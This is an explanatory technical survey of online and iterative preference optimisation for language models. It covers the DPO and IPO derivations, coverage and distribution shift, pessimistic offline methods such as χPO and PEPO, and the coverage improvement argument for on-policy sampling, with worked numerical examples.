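# Online and iterative preference optimisation: exploration, distribution shift and whether offline guarantees carry over

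## Learning from comparisons, and what changes when the model supplies the responses

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. In building a chat assistant, this step comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Training on comparisons changes which responses the model gives most often. Comparisons are appealing partly because people can often tell which of two summaries is better in much less time than they would need to write a good one.

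For several years the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on the comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss computed on the pairs could replace both stages. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), made preference training feasible for small groups, and developers of open models still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, as recent examples, though he thinks DPO produces a solid model rather than the best one.

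In its original form, DPO learns from a dataset collected before training. By 2024, many developers instead had the model being trained write the responses. The loss can stay the same, but each update now changes the data for the next one, and much of the theory behind such losses assumes fixed data.

### Scores, comparisons and the penalty for drifting

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is the text it returns. A policy, written π, is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns each possible response a probability π(y|x). This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). It is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so practitioners work with its logarithm. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label from a human or AI annotator marking one response as the winner, y_w, and the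 other as the loser, y_l.

To learn from labels one needs some account of where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y) and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

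Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact.

High scores are not the only goal. A reward model is reliable only near the responses on which developers fitted it, and a policy that chases the score alone can collapse onto a single response. RLHF therefore penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

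$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty. Some papers use its inverse, η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty and a larger update.

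### From the objective to the DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator on the right is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). It does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), which depends on the prompt and the scores but not on π. Call the resulting distribution π*. The objective is now −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), and since a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments coincide, the best policy is π* itself:

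$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

One extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the score instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

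$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, and the term cancels. What remains is the chance of winning a comparison, written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference. Now put the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of π* and choose its parameters θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

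$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

Four log-probabilities are enough to compute it. Suppose β = 0.1 and the two models give the pair these values:

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −44 | −46 |
| Policy under training | −42 | −47 |
| Change | +2 | −1 |

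The changes differ by 3. Multiplying this difference by β gives 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, when the policy still equals the reference, the changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Each gradient step raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, with a weight of σ(−0.3) = 0.43 here. The weight is larger for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly and shrinks towards zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

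Because the loss depends only on the difference, a policy with log-probabilities of −46 for the winner and −51 for the loser has the same loss of 0.554, even though the winner is about seven times less likely than under the reference. Lambert points to this kind of fall in probability in a training run of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model. When both responses in a pair lose probability, that probability moves to responses outside the pair, and a dataset fixed in advance may contain no information about them.

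Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a different weakness. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can match the labels only with an infinite gap in scores, and DPO then drives the loser's probability to zero whatever the value of β. Small samples produce such certainty by accident: when the better response truly wins 80% of the time, three labels out of three will favour it about half the time. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target:

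$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

For the pair in the table, the log-ratio is 3, the target at β = 0.1 is 5, and the loss is 4. Training raises the log-ratio towards 5 and would lower it if it went higher. With two responses, a uniform reference and a label that always favours the same response, IPO gives the winner 62% of the probability at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. IPO's objective also differs from DPO's. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, IPO maximises the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy μ, minus the same KL penalty, and needs no scores.

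### Three ways to collect the pairs

Either loss works with pairs from any source. In offline training the source is a dataset that is complete before training starts:

1. For each prompt, draw two responses from a data-collecting policy μ and ask an annotator to label them.
2. Close the dataset.
3. Minimise the loss over it.

Rafailov and colleagues intended the responses to come from the reference policy itself. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets whose responses come from other models. If the model that produced the responses is unavailable, the DPO recipe starts by training a reference policy on the winning responses, which narrows the mismatch between the reference policy and that model.

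Iterative DPO collects data in a few large batches:

1. Start from π_0 = π_ref.
2. In round k, draw a batch of prompts, sample two responses to each from π_k, and obtain labels.
3. Minimise the loss on these pairs to get π_{k+1}.
4. Return to step 2 until the last round.

The name covers procedures that differ in the data they train on and the reference model they use. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that fits each policy only to the newest batch and always keeps the initial model as the reference. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds new pairs to all those collected so far. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a variant in which π_k becomes the reference for round k+1, so the objective changes along with the data.

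At the far end, every step uses fresh pairs:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask an annotator which is better.
4. Take one gradient step on that pair, and return to step 1.

Human annotators could not keep up with this at an affordable cost. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a second language model instead. Their policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and a large PaLM 2 chose between its responses, 128 pairs to a batch. The researchers ran each pair through the large model in both orders and averaged the two results, because a response's position tends to bias such models. The sampled responses depend on the policy's parameters, and so in principle do the labels, but the researchers computed the gradient as if each labelled pair were fixed, exactly as in offline training.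 Any offline loss therefore fits into the loop unchanged, and they ran it with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

The annotator agreed with human raters on about 71% of comparisons. It was also easy to steer, and instructing it to prefer short responses cut the policy's average output length from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters preferred the online models to their offline counterparts, but the offline models had learned from human labels and the online ones from AI labels, so sampling was not the only difference between them.

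Authors use the terms "online" and "on-policy" inconsistently. Comparisons are usually called offline if they are collected before training starts and online if they are collected during it, while responses are on-policy if the current policy generated them. Guo and colleagues require online methods to be on-policy as well, whereas *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows for online methods that are off-policy. The looser usage is more practical. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, for example, collects labels during training but pairs one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Iterative training is also an intermediate case, since a batch that was on-policy when the model generated it becomes slightly more off-policy with every gradient step.

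### When the best response is missing from the data

Online training should correct distribution shift, which is a difference between the responses a model learned from and those that it, or its successor, produces. Guo and colleagues separate an initial shift, present when another model wrote the dataset, from a gradual one that develops as training changes the policy. Fine-tuning on the dataset's responses can shrink the initial shift but not the gradual one. To check that the initial shift is real, they compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large assigned to its own summaries and to summaries by a small PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 summaries were clearly less probable. Distribution shift also affects a reward model if developers fit it to old comparisons and then use it to score new responses.

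Why a mismatch should do harm is easiest to see in miniature. Take one prompt with three possible responses, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 3. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Someone collects an unlimited number of labels, but μ produces only y₁ and y₂, never y₃, which is the best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this set-up to show that the IPO loss then has infinitely many minimisers, and the same goes for DPO. The labels reveal that y₁ beats y₂ 73% of the time. That fixes the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂) at 2.7 and leaves π(y₃) free. All of the following policies fit the data perfectly:

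| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives y₃ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Leaves y₃ at its reference probability | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Optimal | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 2.07 |

Value here means the objective defined earlier, expected score minus β times the KL divergence. More labels of the same kind would never distinguish these policies. The policy that training reaches depends on the starting point and the optimiser. A real language model shares parameters across responses, so training on y₁ and y₂ would also change the probability of y₃, perhaps in the right direction, but the labels do not determine which way.

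In the example, μ lacks coverage, which is how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses a good policy would produce. One simple measure is the largest ratio π*(y)/μ(y), with higher values meaning poorer coverage. This ratio is 2.5 if μ is uniform over the three responses, 84 if μ produces y₃ with probability 0.01, and infinite in the example. Kim and colleagues use a finer measure, which compares how widely the features of responses vary under the two policies. It never exceeds the ratio and can be far smaller, because comparisons between some responses can provide information about similar ones.

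Regret measures how much value a learner loses before it finds good responses. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use, summed over rounds. A learner that never gives y₃ loses 1.86 per round, or 18.6 over ten rounds. A learner that samples from its own policy quickly does better here. When it starts from the uniform reference, 44% of its first pairs compare y₃ with another response, and the labels soon show that y₃ wins.

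The fix worked because the starting policy already gave y₃ a third of its probability. If y₃ instead had a probability of one in a million, with y₁ and y₂ sharing the rest, a batch of 10,000 on-policy pairs would have a 2% chance of containing it. How much this matters depends on β. At β = 1, the optimal policy would give y₃ only about once in 90,000 responses, so missing it would make almost no difference. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give y₃ more than 99% of the time, but the learner would have almost no chance of discovering this from the batch.

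### Preferences that no score can express

The discussion so far has assumed that every response has a score. General preferences drop that assumption. Each pair has some probability of going one way, and the probabilities for different pairs need not be consistent with each other. For example, three annotators might rank the responses paper, rock and scissors as follows, best first: paper, rock, scissors; rock, scissors, paper; scissors, paper, rock. Each annotator is coherent, but one picked at random prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors, and scissors to paper, each with probability 2/3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that pooled preferences can form cycles even when no individual's do. Scores impose a single order from best to worst, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) stresses, and no such order fits this cycle. With balanced data, the best Bradley–Terry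 fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

There is then no best response, so the goal needs restating. One proposal, summarised in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), is to treat the problem as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy chooses each of the three responses with equal probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a batch-by-batch algorithm for this goal, with a squared loss much like IPO's.

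Cycles also change how the choice of data affects training. If Bradley–Terry holds, labels are unlimited and μ gives every response some probability, DPO reaches the same optimum whatever μ is. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile this is, using the exact solution for IPO, in which a response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(η × its chance of beating a draw from μ) before normalisation. For the three annotators, with β = 0.1, a uniform reference and data that are 80% scissors and 10% each of the others, the trained policy gives rock 71% of the time. If that policy supplies the next batch and the reference stays the same, the next policy favours paper, at 58%, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

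### Four views of what the loop requires

Researchers draw four different conclusions from this. Some think a fixed dataset is enough if its pairs are good and cover the responses that matter. Kim and colleagues argue that sampling from the current policy is enough, because with large enough batches each update improves the coverage of the next. Xie and colleagues call that passive exploration. They argue that the learner must explore deliberately, with an objective that favours poorly known responses, because a policy that seldom produces the best response may take impractically long to find it. Chen and colleagues see the loop itself as the danger, and would control how much of the data comes from the current policy and how closely the reference follows it. The disagreement is partly about properties of the starting model, such as how often it already produces the responses developers want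 to reinforce, and partly about whether real preferences have scores behind them and how strong a penalty developers are willing to keep. It is also about whether the guarantees for offline losses carry over. Those losses come with consistency results, which guarantee that minimising the loss also minimises ranking errors, but it is not obvious that this still holds when the learner chooses its own data.

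## The view that a fixed dataset is enough

Training on stored pairs needs no annotator on call and no text generation, which takes much of the time in online training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. One pass of DPO took 3 hours, compared with 18 for a variant that also sampled from the model. A fixed dataset also makes experiments easier to reproduce. Two groups that train on the same public pairs can attribute a difference in results to their methods, whereas two online runs produce different data once their policies differ.

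Theory also supports this view. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data cover enough responses, minimising the DPO loss gives a nearly optimal policy. The dispute is about how much coverage this result requires.

### Global and partial coverage

The most demanding condition is global coverage. Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the data, and require a constant C_glo such that

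$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

"Every policy" includes those that always give the same response, so the reference policy must assign each possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so C_glo must be at least that large. Song and colleagues prove that, under this condition, DPO's policy falls short of the best value by at most an amount proportional to C_glo√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the policy's implied scores on responses from the reference policy.

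Partial coverage limits the same ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. This weaker condition is enough for RLHF, with the smaller constant in place of C_glo. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, so the condition doesn't need to cover policies further away. The paper calls this procedure online reinforcement learning, but it uses a fixed set of preference labels, as DPO does, and the reward model scores the new responses. The theorem therefore concerns the benefit of sampling from the policy without collecting new comparisons.

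DPO needs more because labels on y₁ and y₂ do not determine the probability of y₃, as the earlier three-response example showed. Suppose the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the probability each and never gives y₃. With the same scores of 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, and β = 1, the best policy gives y₁ 73% of the time and y₂ 27%. A policy that gives y₁ 66% of the time, y₂ 24% and y₃ 10% has the same DPO loss, and its implied scores for y₁ and y₂ are only 0.11 too low. But because this policy sometimes gives y₃ and the reference never does, its KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its value is minus infinity. Song and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that accurate scores on covered responses guarantee nothing about DPO's value once global coverage fails. They prove a similar result for IPO.

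The divergence is infinite only because the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, and if the reference log-probability of y₃ were −60, the divergence would be about 5.8. At β = 1, that penalty would still be much larger than the one-point difference between y₁ and y₂. A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that the loss permits such a policy, not that gradient descent will find it. In a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO did raise the average probability of the absent half.

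Language models treat responses as related, however, which strengthens the case for offline training. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, with y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1), and the weights are 1 and 10. (Song and colleagues use this example but print the weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst response.) A model can learn from labels on y₁ and y₂ that y₂ scores 4.5 points higher. Because y₂ is halfway between the other two, y₃ must score another 4.5 points higher. Starting from a uniform reference at β = 1, DPO would then give y₃ 99% of the probability and cut y₂ from 33% to 1%, although y₂ wins nearly every comparison in the data. In a larger simulation, with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, although it was missing from the data. The probabilities of both responses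 in a pair can therefore fall because the model is generalising correctly, but this depends on whether its features match whatever determines people's preferences.

### HyPO: new samples without new labels

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a dataset of other responses cannot reveal it. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) estimates it directly. The method minimises

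$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where w sets the weight of the extra penalty. Each step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and lowers the probability of those that have become much likelier than under the reference. Nobody labels the new responses. In the example above, one sample in ten would be y₃, with a log-ratio of about 58, and the penalty would push it down hard.

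On a standard Reddit summarisation task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. It also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 49 compared with DPO's 69. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. But HyPO had an additional length penalty in that experiment, so KL control may not explain the whole gain. On summarisation, HyPO still did worse than RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. HyPO still uses fixed labels, but it loses much of the time saved by training offline.

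### Pessimism

Pessimism is a purely offline way to handle distribution shift. Instead of collecting new samples, the learner discounts responses about which the data contain little information. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality falls. The paper argues that the algorithm is partly at fault, and that a better one could get more from the same preference pairs.

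Their complaint about the KL penalty is that it grows too slowly. Consider a policy that always gives one response, whose reference probability is p. If the reference wrote the data, the number of labels on that response is proportional to p, and the error in its estimated score grows roughly as 1/√p. The KL divergence grows only as log(1/p). At p = 1/1000 it is 6.9. Huang and colleagues use a measure that keeps pace with the error:

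$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

For the same policy this is 1,000. Up to constants it equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and gives chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) its name. The objective is the expected score minus β times both divergences. The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, so that the derivation of DPO still goes through. The resulting loss differs from DPO's in one function:

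$$\ell_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

Here z is π_θ/π_ref for the winner or the loser, and clipping limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R when true scores lie between 0 and R. DPO uses only log z, and adding z penalises large increases in probability more heavily. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while the limit under the new penalty is on the order of 11.

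The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π* one cares to name. With n comparisons and β tuned to π*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J is the expected true score without any penalty, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V limits the score differences those policies imply. The data need to cover only π* well, a condition called single-policy concentrability. Tuning β requires knowing C^π*, and without it the bound grows in proportion to C^π* instead of its square root. The result also assumes that the reference policy wrote the data and that the model can represent the optimum of the new objective.

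Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, which appear in the table below with n = 1,000. The learner knows only that one of two score functions is correct. Both give the safe response ½ and the filler 0. One gives the good response 1 and the bad response 0, and the other reverses them. There is about a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 pairs contains either of these two rare responses, and then the data cannot distinguish the two functions. Suppose the learner picks the wrong one:

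| Policy | Safe | Good | Bad | Filler | True expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 49.9% | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 94% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 99% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.50 |

DPO and χPO start from the same mistaken scores. At β = 0.05, DPO puts nearly all its probability on a response for which there is no data, while χPO still favours the safe one. A stronger penalty mostly fixes DPO's error here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β fixes it.

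Their experiment shows a similar pattern. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the summarisation task, with GPT-4o as judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a normal setting for DPO, the two methods were about equal, with win rates of 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, the win rates fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 0.5%. So χPO's advantage is mainly that its performance drops less under bad settings. On this evidence, a developer who can already tune DPO well would gain little from χPO.

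Pessimism also depends on preferences being determined by underlying scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, covering the target policy is not enough. They construct two sets of preferences that no offline algorithm can reliably tell apart, even though the data cover an unbeaten policy well in both, so every algorithm does badly on at least one. The learner also needs data on opponents' responses to know that no opponent beats a policy. An iterative version of χPO, which plays against itself using a preference model fitted to the fixed data, does have a guarantee if the data cover a good reply to each policy.

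### When nobody knows where the data came from

The assumption that the reference policy wrote the data fails for UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. In February 2026 researchers at the Swiss university EPFL proposed a method that doesn't need them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several models. Their pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) splits the pairs into L separate subsets D₁ to D_L, trains a policy on each, and combines them by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response:

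$$\pi_\ell = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{D_\ell}\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(y_w,y_l) + s_\ell\big), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y|x) \propto \min_{\ell}\, \pi_\ell(y|x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

Here h_π is the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss. The shift s_ℓ is positive or zero, and lets a policy fit the same labels with a smaller margin. The term ζ_ℓ corrects for differences in scale between the policies. Ignoring that correction, if three policies give a response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, its weight is the smallest of the three, 0.02. Nobody can compute the normalising sum over all responses, but one can sample without it by drawing a response from the first policy, keeping it with probability 0.02/0.30 (about 7%), and drawing again if it is rejected.

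For this method the coverage coefficient C* is the average of π*/μ over the responses of π*, with the unknown data-collecting policy μ in place of the reference. The bound is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{out}}) \;\le\; \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where J_β includes the KL penalty and Õ hides logarithmic factors and powers of R. The learner needs to know neither μ nor C*. The price is the factor |X||Y|², the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. The proof treats each response as a separate entry in a table, so for a language model the bound is far too large to be informative. It also prescribes more policies than anyone would train. With one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the formula for L gives 19, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three. Barla and colleagues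 name the extension to general models as the main open problem.

The experiments used UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% and χPO's was 70.7%; with Mistral-7B, they were 87.2% and 82.8%. These runs combined the policies token by token, which is faster than the exact sampler but not covered by the theorem. Since the policies are small add-ons to one frozen model, they may also make the same mistakes, which taking the minimum cannot correct. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

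### Making old data resemble new data

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, defend offline data in a different way. They accept that online training usually does better, but doubt that the source of the data is the reason. They start from prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people judge uncertain prospects. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes, so a 20% chance of winning $100 might feel like 30%. For a language model, they take the outcome to be log(π_θ/π_ref), the change in a response's log-probability. Human utility then depends on how likely people perceive each outcome to be. This perceived distribution is a distorted version of the model's own, so on-policy samples come fairly close to it, while responses from a much better or worse model do not. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in utility is small when the sampled distribution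 is close to the perceived one, and conclude that training could adjust data from any source to match.

Their first scheme rejects each token with a probability that depends on its ratio π_θ/π_ref. Rejected tokens stay in the text but contribute nothing to the gradient. The version they recommend instead clips each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.06 has no further effect on the update. They show that PPO's clipping is a special case of the random scheme. The second change replaces the reference policy every k steps with the policy from just before the latest update.

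They applied both changes to DPO and two other methods: Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training, and the modified methods closed that gap using only the offline data. The comparison was fairly even, since the same reward model labelled both sets of responses and the volume of data was similar. Compared with plain offline GRPO, modified GRPO took about twice as long and online GRPO more than twelve times as long, hence the claim of a sixfold speed-up. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that drew new samples 64 times less often matched the accuracy of fully online training, at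 59.3%. Those samples still came from the model during training, so this result supports sampling less often, not training on a fixed dataset.

It is unclear how much of this is due to perception. Nobody has measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's responses, and the researchers borrow the curve from studies of gambling. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, which could also have helped by keeping each step small. Updating the reference also changes the objective, because the penalty then limits recent change rather than total drift from the starting model. The guarantees above for a fixed reference therefore no longer apply. The method also needed suitable data. Training on the quarter of responses with the lowest average token probability under the initial model gave clearly worse results. Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical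 regularity, not a guarantee. It seems to hold when the stored responses already resemble what the model might write, which is a form of coverage.

### What the data leave out

None of these methods can learn about a response when the data cover neither it nor anything similar. χPO and PEPO are guaranteed to find a policy about as good as any that the data cover well, but there is little guarantee that they will match the best policy if the data cover it poorly. In the table of four responses, χPO's caution secures a score of 0.50, but the good response would score 1. Huang and colleagues accept that no algorithm could find that response from those 1,000 pairs, and a lower bound shows that offline learners face this limit more generally. Experiments that vary the source of the responses can test how often real datasets have such gaps.

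More labels could fill the gap if they covered the right responses. DPO's failed policy in that table gives the bad response 96% of the time and the safe one 4%. If 1,000 new pairs were sampled from it, about 80 would compare the two. That would be enough to show that the learner had picked the wrong score function and, by elimination, which response was the good one.

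## The view that sampling from the current model is enough

A learner that samples from its own policy collects evidence about its own mistakes, as the failed DPO policy would in that example. Ordinary online DPO may therefore be enough, without a bonus for rare responses or a measure of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues set out to prove that it is. Earlier theory had mostly analysed algorithms with added exploration, whose objectives are often impractical to optimise, but developers were already seeing large gains from switching to on-policy data alone.

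### How each batch improves the next

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and β = 0.1. The better response wins two-thirds of comparisons, but the reference policy produces it only once in 1,000 responses. That win rate corresponds to a score lead of log 2, so the optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and produces it about half the time.

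Only pairs that contain both responses are informative. They make up 0.2% of pairs from the reference policy and 50% of pairs from the optimal policy. The ratio of these shares, 250, is the coverage C on the finer measure that Kim and colleagues use. Now run iterative DPO with 20,000 pairs per round, and suppose that each fit comes out one standard error too low:

| Round | Better response under the sampling policy | Informative pairs | Error in log-odds after the fit |
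|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1,300 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 36% | 9,300 | 0.22 |

The first fit is poor, but it raises the probability of the better response from 0.1% to 3.5%, so the second batch contains over 30 times as many informative pairs. A learner that drew all 60,000 pairs from the reference policy would end with an error of 1.9 and would need about 4.6 million pairs to match the online result.

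Kim and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with linear softmax policies. These adjust the reference policy through d numerical features of each response, φ(x, y):

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The vector θ holds one weight per feature, and its length is at most R. The optimal policy's weights, θ*, equal the true score's weights divided by β, so R is larger when the penalty is weaker. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, R is about 10.

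Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy whose weights lie within a distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^{2r}. If the current policy π_k is within r_k of the target, one round works as follows:

1. The learner fits n labelled pairs from π_k. Its predicted win probabilities become accurate on pairs of that kind, with a mean squared error that falls as 1/n.
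2. Because scores are bounded, the logistic function is never too flat to invert. Accurate win probabilities therefore imply accurate score differences on the same pairs.
3. Any combination of features that varies under the optimal policy also varies under π_k, by at least 1/C(r_k) as much. Accurate score differences therefore imply accurate weights.

Together these steps give

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\le\; \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

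where A collects factors that stay nearly constant between rounds. A smaller error means better coverage, which makes the next error smaller still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

The process starts only if the batch size n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R). It continues only if no later stage needs a much larger batch than the first, and the proof assumes that C(r) grows smoothly enough to ensure this. Each round then multiplies the error by some factor ρ below one, so the error after K rounds is at most Rρ^K, until it reaches a floor set by the noise in a single batch. With R = 10 and ρ = ½, ten rounds bring the error below 0.01. A smaller ρ would take fewer rounds, but the required batch size grows as 1/ρ².

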